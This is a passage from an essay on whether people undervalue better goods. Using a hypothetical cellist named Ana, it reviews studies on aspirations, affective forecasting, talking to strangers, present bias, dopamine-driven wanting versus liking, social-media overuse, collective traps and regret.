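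The example also depends on counting the satisfaction of reaching a higher aim as a real benefit. Without it, practising would be worth 6 − 7 = −1 and not practising 2, so Ana would be right not to practise. Someone who thinks this satisfaction is only pride will not consider her situation a trap.

In *Aspirations and Inequality*, Genicot and Ray (2017) model people as basing their goals on the incomes around them, so the same society can inspire some of its members and discourage others. In the model, a goal moderately above a person's present position encourages her to invest, but one far above it leads to frustration. If the rich pull away from everyone else, a poorer person's goal could move from moderately above her position to far above it.

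### Trying to raise people's aims

If low aims hold people back, raising those aims should change what people do even if nothing else in their lives improves. Tanguy Bernard, Stefan Dercon, Kate Orkin and Alemayehu Seyoum Taffesse (2014) tested this in remote villages in Ethiopia. They invited a random group of adults to watch about an hour of short documentaries about people from similar communities who had done well in farming or small business without help from the government or charities. A second group watched an entertainment programme, and a third only answered survey questions. Six months later, aspirations had risen somewhat in the first group but not in the other two. The first group also saved more, enrolled more of their children in school and spent more on schooling.

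The entertainment group rules out the possibility that a rare evening out explains the change. But the films may have taught people something about farming or trade as well as raising their aspirations, and people who had watched hopeful films might have given the researchers hopeful answers. The effects were larger for people who began with higher aspirations. That fits a model in which people need to be within reach of the next step, but it is disappointing if the aim is to help the most resigned. The team returned about five years later and reported that families who had seen the documentaries were still investing more, including in their children's education.

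In India, a 1993 law reserved a third of village council leaderships for women, and West Bengal chose the villages at random. Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo, Rohini Pande and Petia Topalova (2012) surveyed adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages there. In villages without a reserved seat, parents and adolescents had higher ambitions for boys than for girls. In villages that had reserved the post for two terms, this gap was 20 percent smaller among parents and 32 percent smaller among adolescents. The gap between boys and girls in completed schooling disappeared, and girls spent less time on chores.

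Beaman and colleagues found no sign that jobs for young women had improved, so they concluded that the leaders mainly served as role models. If so, many girls could have stayed in school all along, and low aims helped keep them out. This is some of the best evidence that people sometimes want a better good too little. It isn't conclusive, because the leaders' policies may also have helped girls stay in school. Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) found that women leaders in the state invested more in drinking water, which may have reduced the time some girls spent fetching it.

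Raising aims can also backfire. David McKenzie, Aakash Mohpal and Dean Yang (2022) encouraged a random group of poor entrepreneurs in the Philippines to set higher financial goals. These people set more ambitious savings goals, but nearly all of them fell far short. Two years later they had saved no more than the others, were borrowing and investing less in their businesses, and believed they had less control over their lives. This is roughly what happens to Ana when she aims for 10. Sarah Janzen and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in a survey in rural Nepal. People invested more in the future as their aspirations rose above their present position, but beyond a certain point they invested less. The survey can't show which caused which, though the Philippine experiment makes frustration a plausible explanation.

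Sometimes a new desire fades. Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga (2021) studied a charity programme that gave better houses to some families in Latin American slums. At first, the neighbours who were left out became keener to improve their own homes. But they didn't invest any more in them, presumably because they couldn't afford to, and within a couple of years the extra keenness had gone. Perhaps they had decided that the new houses were nothing special, as the fox did with the grapes. Or they may have still thought the houses were better but stopped hoping for one, in which case a grant or a cheap loan should bring the desire back.

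## Errors in predicting which goods will satisfy

An affective forecast is a prediction of how good or bad an experience will feel. Ana makes two every evening when she expects an hour of cello practice to be tedious and an hour of videos to be pleasant. If she is wrong about either, she may choose the worse hour while trying to pick the better one.

In the simplest kind of study, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group imagines an experience and predicts how it would feel, while the other has the experience and reports how it did feel. If F is the average prediction and X the average report, the error is

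F − X,

which is negative when people expected too little. Other researchers question the same people before and after. This shows who was wrong and by how much, but making a prediction could affect the later report.

Researchers often report the error as an effect size, which is the gap divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how much the answers vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. X measures feelings, so only a hedonist can treat it as the whole of V.

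### Why forecasts go wrong

People make these errors partly because they focus on a single feature of what they are imagining. In 1998, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. The weather comes to mind first when people compare the two places, but students in California spend most of their time thinking about other things. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* similarly says that imagined experiences leave out context. Supplying the context seems to help. When Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2000) asked some college football fans to list what else they would be doing in the days after a game, those fans predicted that the result would affect their happiness less than other fans did.

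People also forget that they adapt. They get used to good things and find ways to make the best of bad ones. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues call overlooking the second kind of adaptation "immune neglect", because that adaptation works something like an immune system against disappointment.

They also misread other people. A conversation depends on someone else's interest, and people tend to underestimate it.

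Only this last cause consistently makes people expect too little, and it applies only to goods that involve other people. Focusing on one feature can mislead in either direction. Ana may expect too little from the cello if she thinks about tuning and scales, or too much if she thinks about playing Bach by candlelight. Matthew Ruby and colleagues (2011) found that people underestimated how much they would enjoy exercise, partly because they gave too much weight to the unpleasant first few minutes.

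### Talking to strangers

In *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude*, Epley and Schroeder (2014) reported ten experiments on buses and trains, in cabs and in waiting rooms. In one, they randomly assigned commuters near Chicago to talk to a stranger on the train, sit alone or do what they usually did. Those who talked had the most pleasant journeys. Other commuters, asked only to predict how they would feel, expected talking to be the least pleasant of the three.

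Both introverts and extraverts enjoyed talking, according to The Psychologist. Discover's *You'd Be Happier If You Talked to Strangers More Often* reports that in a waiting-room experiment, the strangers also said the conversation had made them happier.

Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study* reports that participants thought about 40 percent of strangers would be willing to talk, whereas everyone they approached was. But participants chose whom to approach, and presumably avoided people who were asleep or wearing headphones. The share of all passengers willing to talk is probably between 40 and 100 percent.

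In the London follow-up, *Hello, stranger?*, Schroeder, Lyons and Epley gave 383 commuters the same three instructions and questioned them before and after the journey. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant a normal commute, those asked to talk averaged 0.89, against 0.35 for those who sat alone (an effect size of 0.55) and 0.41 for those who did as usual (0.50). Unlike those in the earlier study, the London commuters had expected talking to be the best of the three. They predicted 0.73, so they underestimated it by an effect size of only 0.17.

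The researchers traced the difference to an accidental change in wording. People in Chicago had imagined *trying* to have a conversation, while people in London had imagined having one. The researchers then surveyed another 148 London commuters. Those who imagined succeeding predicted 1.00, while those who imagined trying predicted only 0.48, which was not reliably better than sitting alone. So these people dreaded starting the conversation rather than having it. They resemble the version of Ana who wants the cello as much as it is worth but underestimates her chance of learning to play it.

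Several things might make talking look better than it is. After hearing their instructions, 11 percent of the London commuters asked to talk dropped out, compared with 1 percent of those asked to sit alone. The people who left may have been the ones who would have hated talking. Of the 127 who stayed, 28 didn't talk to anyone. Schroeder and colleagues rightly included them in the main results, but couldn't include the people who had left. An instruction from a researcher also gives a shy person an excuse to speak. And each experiment covered one journey, whereas a regular commuter might worry about having to talk to the same person every morning.

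One study seems to conflict with these experiments. Quoidbach and colleagues (2019) questioned people at intervals during their ordinary lives and found that they were less happy when they were with strangers than they had been at the previous check. Schroeder and colleagues reply that this study couldn't separate people talking to strangers from people merely near them, for instance in a doctor's waiting room. That is a good reply, but it doesn't settle how much people would enjoy conversations that nobody had asked them to start.

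Practice may correct the error. Gillian Sandstrom, Erica Boothby and Gus Cooney (2022) had people talk to strangers every day for a week and found that they became less pessimistic about these conversations. Commuters may therefore stay too pessimistic because they rarely talk to strangers. But pessimism can't be the only reason Londoners stay quiet. They expected to enjoy talking more than a normal commute, yet only 14 percent said they regularly talked to other passengers.

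### Deeper talk, idle thought and a walk outside

In *Overly Shallow?*, Kardas, Kumar and Epley paired up 50 financial executives, most of whom didn't know each other, and gave each pair ten minutes to discuss four personal questions, including one about a time they had cried in front of someone. The executives overestimated how awkward they would feel by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and underestimated how happy they would feel about the conversation by about 2.5. The effect sizes were 1.74 and 1.92, which are very large, partly because averaging each pair's answers smooths out differences between individuals. The executives also greatly underestimated how interested their partners would be.

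It is less clear that people underrate deep conversations in particular. In a second experiment, 89 pairs of master's students discussed either personal questions or trivial ones, such as how often they had their hair cut. Those with the personal questions overestimated the awkwardness far more (an effect size of 2.23, against 0.55). But both groups underestimated how connected they would feel, and by about the same amount. Those who had discussed the personal questions also reported feeling lonelier afterwards. Kardas and colleagues, who hadn't predicted this, suggest that remembering embarrassment and tears might explain it.

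In a third experiment, 100 pairs discussed questions that one of them had written. Deeper questions made people feel more connected than their usual questions did, but not reliably happier. People also predicted their conversations with friends, partners or relatives more accurately than those with strangers. Close relationships are among the best goods most people have, so this counts against the idea that the better a good is, the more people underrate it.

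Students also greatly underestimated how much they would enjoy thinking, though they found it only moderately pleasant. In six experiments, Hatano, Ogulmus and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking about thinking*, asked 259 university students in Japan and Britain to sit for up to 20 minutes with nothing to do. In the first, students predicted an average of 2.67 on a 7-point scale that combined enjoyment, interest, engagement and lack of boredom, and later reported 3.34. Another group, who made no prediction, reported 3.71, so making predictions didn't create the gap. The pooled effect size was 0.87 across the experiments that questioned students both before and after.

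Some of the students might just have been relieved that the wait was over, so the researchers interrupted the British students partway through to check. They reported 4.35 during the wait and 4.66 at the end, both well above their predictions. But most of the averages were near the middle of the scale or below it, so the students had overestimated how boring the wait would be rather than missed a great pleasure. Data from earlier studies, in which people made their predictions online and weren't about to sit in the room, showed no reliable gap.

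Nature is another good that people seem to underrate. *We underestimate the benefits of nature* (Jarrett, 2011) describes a study in which Elizabeth Nisbet and John Zelenski divided 150 students in Ottawa into those who took a 17-minute walk and those who only predicted how it would feel. The route was either along a canal to an arboretum or through the university's underground tunnels. The students who walked outside were in a better mood than those who used the tunnels. The forecasters underestimated how good the walk outside would feel and overestimated how good the tunnel walk would feel. A second study, which questioned the same students before and after their walk, found the same pattern on different routes.

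Both errors favour the worse option, as the undervaluation claim predicts. But people who stay indoors usually aren't choosing to walk through a tunnel. We would have learned more if the students had compared the canal walk with an evening at home on their phones.

### Underrated compared with what?

People who expect too little from every option can still choose well, so we need to compare these errors with errors about the alternatives. The London commuters, for example, also underestimated how pleasant their normal commute would be.

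Some of the experiments recorded predictions and experiences for two activities, so we can compare how much better people expected one to be than the other with how much better it was. The numbers below are effect sizes, and a negative number means the first activity came out worse.

| Comparison | Expected advantage | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Talking over sitting alone (London) | 0.38 | 0.55 |
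| Talking over a normal commute (London) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Deeper talk over usual talk (happiness) | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Thinking over reading the news | −1.15 | −0.19 |

The London commuters expected talking to be better than sitting alone, but they underestimated the difference. They slightly overrated talking relative to a normal commute, which is what they would have given up to talk. In the experiment on deeper talk, neither difference in happiness was statistically significant.

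The students who compared thinking with reading the news expected thinking to be much less enjoyable, and 87 percent chose a lottery that gave them a better chance of reading the news. But the two were about equally enjoyable. The students badly underrated thinking, but lost almost no enjoyment by avoiding it. To count this as settling for less, we would need some other reason to think sitting quietly is better. Hatano and colleagues suggest that it may help people plan and be creative, but they didn't measure this.

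The Chicago and Ottawa results support the undervaluation claim better, because people there underrated the option that turned out more enjoyable. But the London results show that answers can depend heavily on whether people imagine having a conversation or trying to start one.

### Expecting too much

Gilbert and Wilson are better known for showing nearly the opposite, that people overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings. They call this the *impact bias*.

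In their best-known example, Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or not getting tenure (a permanent university post). The professors expected the decision to make a big difference. But among former assistant professors at the same university, those who had got tenure within the past five years weren't reliably happier than those who had been denied it. The comparison isn't perfect, since universities don't grant tenure at random. Some of those who were denied it may have found jobs that suited them better.

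Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) made a fairer comparison by studying students whom a university had assigned to houses at random. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one, but a year later the house made little difference to their happiness. They had thought too much about the buildings and too little about the friends they would have wherever they lived.

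Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that the impact bias arose partly because people misunderstood the questions. Researchers might ask a voter how happy she will be if her candidate wins. They mean her happiness in general, but she might answer how happy she will be about the win. If they later ask how happy she is in general, her answer will be lower even if her prediction was right. When Levine and colleagues asked about feelings toward the event both times, the overestimate shrank or disappeared. Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied that they still found the bias in studies whose questions didn't allow this misunderstanding.

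Later work suggests that each side was partly right. Heather Lench and colleagues (2019) studied 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted the strength of their feelings about the event fairly well, but overestimated how much it would change their general mood. So Ana might be right that playing her first concert would thrill her but wrong that it would make her happier day to day, and she needs to predict both to decide how to spend several years.

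The impact bias seems to suggest that people want things too much. But it also applies to bad events, and fear of a bad event can make someone settle for less. When failing at the cello would have hurt Ana by 4, trying was worth only about 0.7, less than her videos at 2. Now suppose she only *expects* failure to hurt by 4, and it would really hurt by 1. Trying is then worth

(1/3 × 10) − (2/3 × 1) ≈ 2.7,

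so she ought to try. She values the cello correctly and settles for the videos because she is too afraid of failing.

### Letting a coin decide

The economist Steven Levitt tested whether people are too cautious about bigger decisions. For a study published in 2021, he set up a website where anyone struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. People tossed more than 20,000 coins over a year. Some were deciding whether to quit a job or end a relationship, and others were considering things like a tattoo.

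Among people who tossed a coin over an important decision, those whose toss came up for making a change were happier six months later than those whose toss came up for carrying on as before. People who toss a coin presumably think their two options are about equally good, so if they make no systematic error, the result shouldn't affect their happiness on average. The difference suggests that they had been undervaluing change, or overvaluing what they already had.

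Many people ignored the coin. Those it told to change were only about 25 percent more likely to do so than the others. People who made a change were happier whatever the coin told them, but this could be because those with the best prospects were readier to leave. To avoid this problem, Levitt compared people by how their coins had landed. If H is average happiness and p is the share who made a change, the estimated effect of a change is

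(H when told to change − H when told not to) / (p when told to change − p when told not to).

As an invented example, suppose 60 percent of people made a change when the coin landed on "change", and 50 percent did when it landed on "no change". If everyone whose coin landed on "change" was on average 0.2 points happier than the others, the estimated effect of making a change would be 0.2 divided by the 0.1 difference in the share who changed, or 2 points.

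Dividing by such a small number also magnifies any flaw in the data. Participants rated their own happiness, and not everyone answered the later surveys. If people whose changes had gone badly were a little less likely to answer, the estimated effect could be substantial even if the true effect were zero. The same could happen if following the coin made people slightly more inclined to say that things were going well. Levitt also surveyed some participants' friends and relatives, whose answers broadly agreed with the participants' own, but these friends and relatives may have been relying on what the participants had told them.

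The participants in Levitt's experiment were also volunteers who were seriously considering a change, and the estimate applies only to those whom the coin could sway. Someone thinking of leaving a job may have had good reasons to do so for months, so the result is little evidence about people who are content. Making a change is also different from choosing the better good, since a cellist who gave up her orchestra to watch videos would have made a change too. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people who are torn about a big decision tend to stay put too long, but weaker evidence that people in general want too little.

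### Which way the errors lean

The goods people underrate in these experiments are mostly cheap and easy to find, such as a chat with a stranger, exercise, a walk by a canal or a quiet quarter of an hour. Several start badly and improve. The things people overrate are mostly achievements and living conditions, such as tenure, a better house or a warmer climate. Lewis would have welcomed these findings, since they suggest that people care too much about ambition and too little about company.

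Unbiased but noisy forecasts could produce the same pattern, however, as with the options people pass over. Suppose activities are worth 5 on average, and the errors in people's forecasts vary as much as the activities' real values do. If both follow a bell curve, activities that people expect to be worth 2 will on average be worth 3.5, and those they expect to be worth 8 will be worth 6.5. The forecasts are still unbiased, because activities that are really worth 8 have an average forecast of 8.

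Hatano and colleagues deny that this kind of effect, called regression to the mean, explains their results, since they didn't pick out students with unusually low forecasts. But they did pick an activity that people tend to avoid, as did the researchers who studied talking to strangers. To find out whether people underrate the better goods in general, researchers would have to draw activities at random from a long list, measure how much people enjoy each one, and check whether people underestimate the most enjoyable ones by the most.

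The evidence is stronger for talking to strangers, because it identifies a reason people consistently expect too little. They underestimate how much a stranger cares about what they have to say, and Kardas and colleagues found that people chose deeper topics when their expectations about this were more accurate. I think these studies support the claim that people undervalue friendly contact with people they don't know well, and perhaps time outdoors, but not a general claim about undervaluation.

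These experiments also provide little evidence about goods that take years to develop. They tested short conversations, waits and walks, which people could enjoy on the first try. Ana's first month with a cello might be as unpleasant as she expects. Her more important forecast is how playing will feel in the fifth year, and a pleasant 17-minute walk can't show whether that forecast is right.

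## Knowing the better good and not pursuing it

Ana may correctly predict that an hour of practice would do her more good than an hour of videos, and still pick up her phone. Aamodt (2017) reports that Parker Schiffer, then a student at Colorado College, knew that climbing and skiing made him happier than Netflix but kept choosing Netflix. He wrote his psychology thesis about why.

### Daunting evenings

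Schiffer and his professor, Tomi-Ann Roberts, turned the thesis into *The paradox of happiness* (2018). *We know what will make us happy, why do we watch TV* (Jarrett, 2017) describes their two online surveys of nearly 300 people. Participants rated dozens of activities, such as watching films, making art and meditating, for how enjoyable, effortful and daunting they were. They also said how often they did each one in a typical week, and which were most and least likely to bring lasting happiness. They tended to link lasting happiness with the more effortful activities but spent much more time on passive ones like watching television.

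The more daunting people found an activity, the less often they did it. To Schiffer and Roberts's surprise, effort did not seem to put people off. But the researchers drew these conclusions from the ratings and did not ask people for their reasons. The cause could also run the other way, since people may find an activity daunting because they rarely do it.

How people divide their time doesn't show that they are making a mistake either. Someone who runs for 40 minutes and watches television for three hours may be using her evening well, even if running does her more good per minute, because a third hour of running would mostly hurt. She is making a mistake only if she would gain by swapping another half-hour of television for running. The participants also rated the demanding activities as less enjoyable, so they may have been giving up some lasting happiness for immediate pleasure, which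 could be a fair exchange.

Their belief about demanding activities seems roughly right. *Skills make you happy* reports five experiments in which people were happier doing things they could get better at with practice than doing things like surfing the web. The researchers attribute this to "flow", the absorption people feel when a task challenges them just enough. But the size of the benefit depended on how skilled people already were, so the result may not apply to Ana's first month of scales.

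Schiffer and Roberts suggest making activities easier to start, for instance by packing a gym bag the night before, but say this advice still needs testing. Ana could leave her cello out of its case with the music open. If she then played most evenings, the effort of getting started had probably been stopping her.

### Sunday's plan and Tuesday's choice

Economists have another explanation, which they call present bias. In a simple version of the formula, a person values her options at

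u₀ + b(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …),

where u₀ is the payoff now, the other terms are later payoffs, and b is a number below 1. Everything in the future shrinks by the same factor, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years. The economist David Laibson made this formula popular in 1997, in a version that also discounts later payoffs a little for each period of waiting.

Suppose an evening of practice would cost Ana 6 in tedium and yield 10 later, both measured against an evening of videos, which we set at 0. Her b is 0.5. On Sunday, when she thinks about practising on Tuesday, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so practice seems worth

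0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2,

and she intends to do it. On Tuesday evening the cost has arrived but the benefit hasn't, so practice is worth

−6 + (0.5 × 10) = −1,

and she watches videos. She has learned nothing new about the cello in between. Practising on Wednesday still looks worth 2, so she puts it off until then, and on Wednesday the same thing happens.

How long this lasts depends on whether she foresees it. If she doesn't, she may go on for years planning to start tomorrow. If she does, she can make skipping unpleasant, for instance by finding a teacher who charges for missed lessons. A charge that bothered her by more than 1 on Tuesday evening would be enough. Her willingness to book the lesson on Sunday also distinguishes present bias from a bad forecast, because if Ana expected to gain nothing from the cello, she would refuse to book even then.

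The example uses a b of 0.5, which is probably too low for most people. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) had students decide how much tedious work to do on different dates, then let them decide again when the first date came. They estimated b for effort at about 0.9. With that figure, practice on Tuesday would be worth −6 + 9 = 3, and Ana would do it. She would skip it only if the effort that night were greater than 9, which is 90% of the later benefit. Present bias of this size causes mistakes when the benefit is only slightly greater than the effort, but it can't by itself explain why someone would pass up a good worth far more than the effort it takes.

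Present bias also depends on timing rather than worth. It discourages things that take effort now and bring benefits later, such as exercise or Greek grammar, and favours immediate pleasures that do harm later, such as a fifth drink. It doesn't discourage dinner with an old friend, which is pleasant at once, and it may save someone from months of overtime for a promotion that would have disappointed her. So it supports the undervaluation claim only to the extent that the benefits of better goods tend to come late.

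Calling Tuesday's choice the mistake assumes that Ana judges better on Sunday. In one respect she does, because she gives the effort and the benefit equal weight. But on Sunday she isn't tired. If a bad day at work raised the effort of practice to 11, she would be right to skip it, and her mistake would have been failing to foresee this on Sunday. She could tell us a week later which judgment was wrong, since neither the tedium of practice nor the appeal of the videos would be influencing her by then. If she usually wished that she had practised, that would point to present bias.

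### Wanting without liking

Ana might also want the videos more than she enjoys them. In 1993 the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that partly separate brain processes produce the motivation to seek a reward and the pleasure of having it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they still hold that the brain's mesolimbic dopamine system drives wanting but not liking. On their theory, drugs can make this system oversensitive for a long time in vulnerable people, who then want the drug more and more without liking it any more than before.

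*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes the wanting in this theory as an urge set off by cues, which is different from a considered wish. The urge's strength depends on the rewards a person associates with the cue and on the current state of her dopamine system. Ana could feel such an urge when her phone buzzes, even if she would sincerely say she wanted to spend the evening on the cello.

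Much of the evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips when they taste sugar, as human babies do. In 1989 Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward systems. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. In later experiments, mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward but showed no more signs of enjoying it. *Does Addiction Have A Subject?* reports the general finding that tampering with this system doesn't reliably change how animals respond to pleasure. This interpretation depends on lip licking being a sign of pleasure, which is plausible but hard to check.

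People can at least say what they feel. Marco Leyton and colleagues (2005) gave cocaine users a drink that temporarily lowered their dopamine. The users craved cocaine less but got just as high from it, which fits the theory. They also took as much of it as before, which fits less well. Some patients who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease start gambling or shopping compulsively, which shows that the drugs affect wanting but not that they leave pleasure unchanged.

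Dopamine may still contribute to some human pleasures, even if it doesn't affect how much rats like sugar. In one experiment, Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it, and a placebo, on different days. People enjoyed music more on the first drug and less on the second.

Wanting and liking can come apart in people who aren't addicted to anything. Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv (2010) found that people who had just failed to win a prize would pay more to get it, but were also readier to trade it away once they had it. This doesn't show that ordinary products oversensitise the brain as drugs can. Robinson and Berridge discuss only a *potential* role for that process in behavioural addictions such as gambling, and it would be a further step to apply it to somebody who watches too many videos. (Researchers have begun to take that step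 with people who talk to AI companions.)

If this explanation fits Ana, her urge to open the app should have grown over the months while her enjoyment stayed level or fell. She could check by rating both every evening for a while. She should also find it much easier to leave the videos alone when her phone is in another room, since the urge depends on the cue. Her problem would then be wanting the videos too much rather than the cello too little, so a stronger wish to play might not help much.

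### Paying to use a phone less

Companies can make money from both gaps, because an app that gives its reward at once and sends cues all day will take up more of a person's time than she planned. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tried to measure how much more. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts. Each installed an app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

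The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made people want them less, as we would expect of a habit.

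Separately, the researchers gave a random 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Nobody had to use it, but 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Over 12 weeks the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep it for another three weeks. Someone who was using her phone exactly as much as she wanted would have no reason to pay for the tool.

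Allcott and colleagues then built a model to estimate the long-run effect of removing temptation. In the model, a person planning ahead values an amount of use x at u(x), but in the moment chooses as if it were worth u(x) + γx, where γ is the strength of temptation. Use today also builds a habit that raises demand tomorrow, so removing temptation would reduce use both directly and by weakening the habit. They estimate a long-run reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use, compared with 22 minutes in the experiment. The long-run figure depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade, and the 22 minutes may depend on the surveys, which walked people through setting their limits. Most people do seem to have known about their problem, since those with neither the payments nor the tool underestimated their future use by only about 4 percent.

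Participants varied widely around this average. In a policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that temptation accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13 percent. They also note that short videos have become far more popular since 2020, so the figures may be out of date for someone like Ana.

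The people who received payments to cut down improved only slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations on a measure of wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better. The researchers found no clear change in happiness, anxiety or satisfaction with life, though six weeks may be too short to show much. It also matters what people did with the time. People paid to leave Facebook for four weeks in an earlier experiment spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. Someone who replaces one easy pleasure with another has resisted temptation but is no closer to a better good.

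The 2026 brief distinguishes features people would choose in advance from features they use but would rather not have. Both kinds increase the time people spend on an app, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have modelled how a platform that maximises engagement can go wrong by treating them alike. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Some newer apps make a person wait, say, two minutes before opening Instagram, instead of blocking it. In the formula, the pause moves the pleasure into the future, where b shrinks it along with the drawbacks, so her choice is closer to the one she would have made on Sunday.

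### A platform its users would rather not have

A person can also overuse an app without any failure of self-control, because everyone she knows is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If nobody else left, users wanted $55 on average for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The researchers then asked the students about deactivating the accounts of every participating student at their university, including their own. This time, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay. Counting those who would have wanted money instead, the average user would pay $24 to have everyone's TikTok account deactivated and $6 for Instagram.

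If we set the value of a campus without TikTok at $0 for the average user, these answers imply that a campus where everyone uses it, including her, is worth −$24 to her. Being the only one to leave would be $55 worse, or −$79. So she stays, which is the correct choice given what everyone else does. When asked why they stayed, people most often cited the fear of missing out. Students given the same questions about map apps valued them even when everyone would lose them together, so the results don't just reflect a dislike of phones or technology companies.

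The exact numbers are uncertain. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may have liked the platforms more, though 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The campus-wide deactivation also never took place, because the researchers didn't recruit enough students. And the answers depended on the question. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, many fewer than would pay to remove it from their campus.

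If Ana watches videos mainly because her friends talk about them, setting a limit on her own phone could leave her worse off. She would do better to persuade her friends to put their phones away on Tuesdays. Her choice to stay on the app is weak evidence of how much she wants the cello, because she stays on it for her friends.

### Regretting what one never did

People looking back on their lives might be able to say whether such choices were mistakes. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec (1994) asked adults whether they most regretted things they had done or things they hadn't, and three quarters chose the things they hadn't. In another study, people compared their most regrettable action with their most regrettable failure to act. When they considered the past week, 53 percent regretted the action more, but when they considered their whole lives, 84 percent regretted the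 failure to act more.

Part of the reason regrets shift over time toward things left undone may be that people can often repair what they did. Someone who marries the wrong person can get divorced, and may be glad of the children, but someone who never proposed has nothing similar to make up for it. Everyone also leaves far more undone than they do, so it isn't surprising if their worst regret is about something they left undone. But that is just as true of a single week, so it doesn't explain the shift.

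Davidai and Gilovich (2017), in *The ideal road not taken*, compared regrets about failed duties, such as not visiting a dying relative, with regrets about not becoming the person one had hoped to be. Across six studies, the regrets that lasted were more often of the second kind, which would include Ana's regret about not learning the cello. But the researchers also found that people are quicker to deal with failures of duty, perhaps by apologising or making amends. Ana's regret might last because nothing prompts her to deal with it, even if she lost less than she would have by failing in a duty.

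Fear of embarrassment can also stop people from trying. Medical Xpress' *Woulda, coulda, shoulda* (2018) gives the example of someone who wants to sing but can't bear to let others hear how bad she is. Gilovich answers that other people notice us less, and judge us more kindly, than we expect. If he is right, a person who keeps quiet for this reason is overestimating the embarrassment she would face, and her later regret may be well founded.

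But regret can also be a wish that requires no sacrifice. At sixty, Ana can wish she had learned the cello, but she no longer has to give up her evenings to practice. The fears and tiredness that stopped her have faded, and she can imagine the concerts without the scales. Gilovich and Medvec (1995) found something like this when they asked people at Cornell University what would happen if a student added a demanding course to a normal term. Former students thought it would do less harm than current students did. Either the current students were too anxious or the former students had forgotten how busy they used to be, and we can't tell which from the comparison.

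People who regret not trying something also tend to overlook the odds that they would have failed. Suppose 100 people each have a one-in-three chance of learning to play well, which would be worth 4 to each who succeeded, while an evening habit of watching videos would be worth 2 to each of them. If they all tried, about 33 would succeed and the total gain would be about 133, compared with 200 from the videos, so they would be right not to try. Yet all 100 could regret it at sixty, each imagining that she would have been one of the 33.

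Daniel Kahneman doubted that regrets about inaction were as painful as regrets about action. In 1998 he, Gilovich and Medvec published a study which found that regrets about actions involved more anger and shame, while regrets about inaction were often wistful and sometimes full of despair. Gilovich and Davidai don't advise everyone to seize every opportunity. According to The Psychologist, they think that someone who cares most about her duties would be wise to think twice before acting.

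A better test would look at regrets that people can still act on. If Ana says at sixty that she wishes she had learned the cello, a teacher could offer her a term of lessons at the ordinary price. If she took them and kept going, her regret would be some evidence that she had wanted it too little at thirty. If she refused, she might have good reasons, such as stiff fingers or fewer years left to enjoy playing. But if her hands were fine and her evenings were still free, she might only like the idea of having learned.

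## What a person's true preferences are supposed to be

Ana books a cello lesson on Sunday, skips it on Tuesday to watch videos, and at sixty may say she should have played. We need to know which of her wants count, or what she would want if she saw things clearly, before we can call any of this a mistake. Economists and philosophers have given several answers. Some make it impossible for her to want too little, because they include no standard that her wants could fall short of.

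### Choice and nothing else

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of buying without making any claims about what goes on in a buyer's head. He assumed only that people are consistent, so if someone buys x when she could have afforded y, she doesn't buy y on another occasion when she could have afforded x. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she obeys it, they can say that she prefers x to y, meaning only that she picks x.

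If Ana watches videos every evening, she obeys the axiom. Samuelson defines her preference as just this pattern of choices, so she can make a mistake only by choosing inconsistently, and no further fact about her could show that she wants the cello too little.

This did no harm while economists were predicting what people would buy. But they also used choices to judge whether people were better off, a practice that the economist Douglas Bernheim traces to the beginnings of revealed preference theory. Amartya Sen attacked the practice in "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973) and "Rational Fools" (1977). He argued that economists were using the word "preference" for both what a person chooses and what makes her better off, though the two need not be the same.

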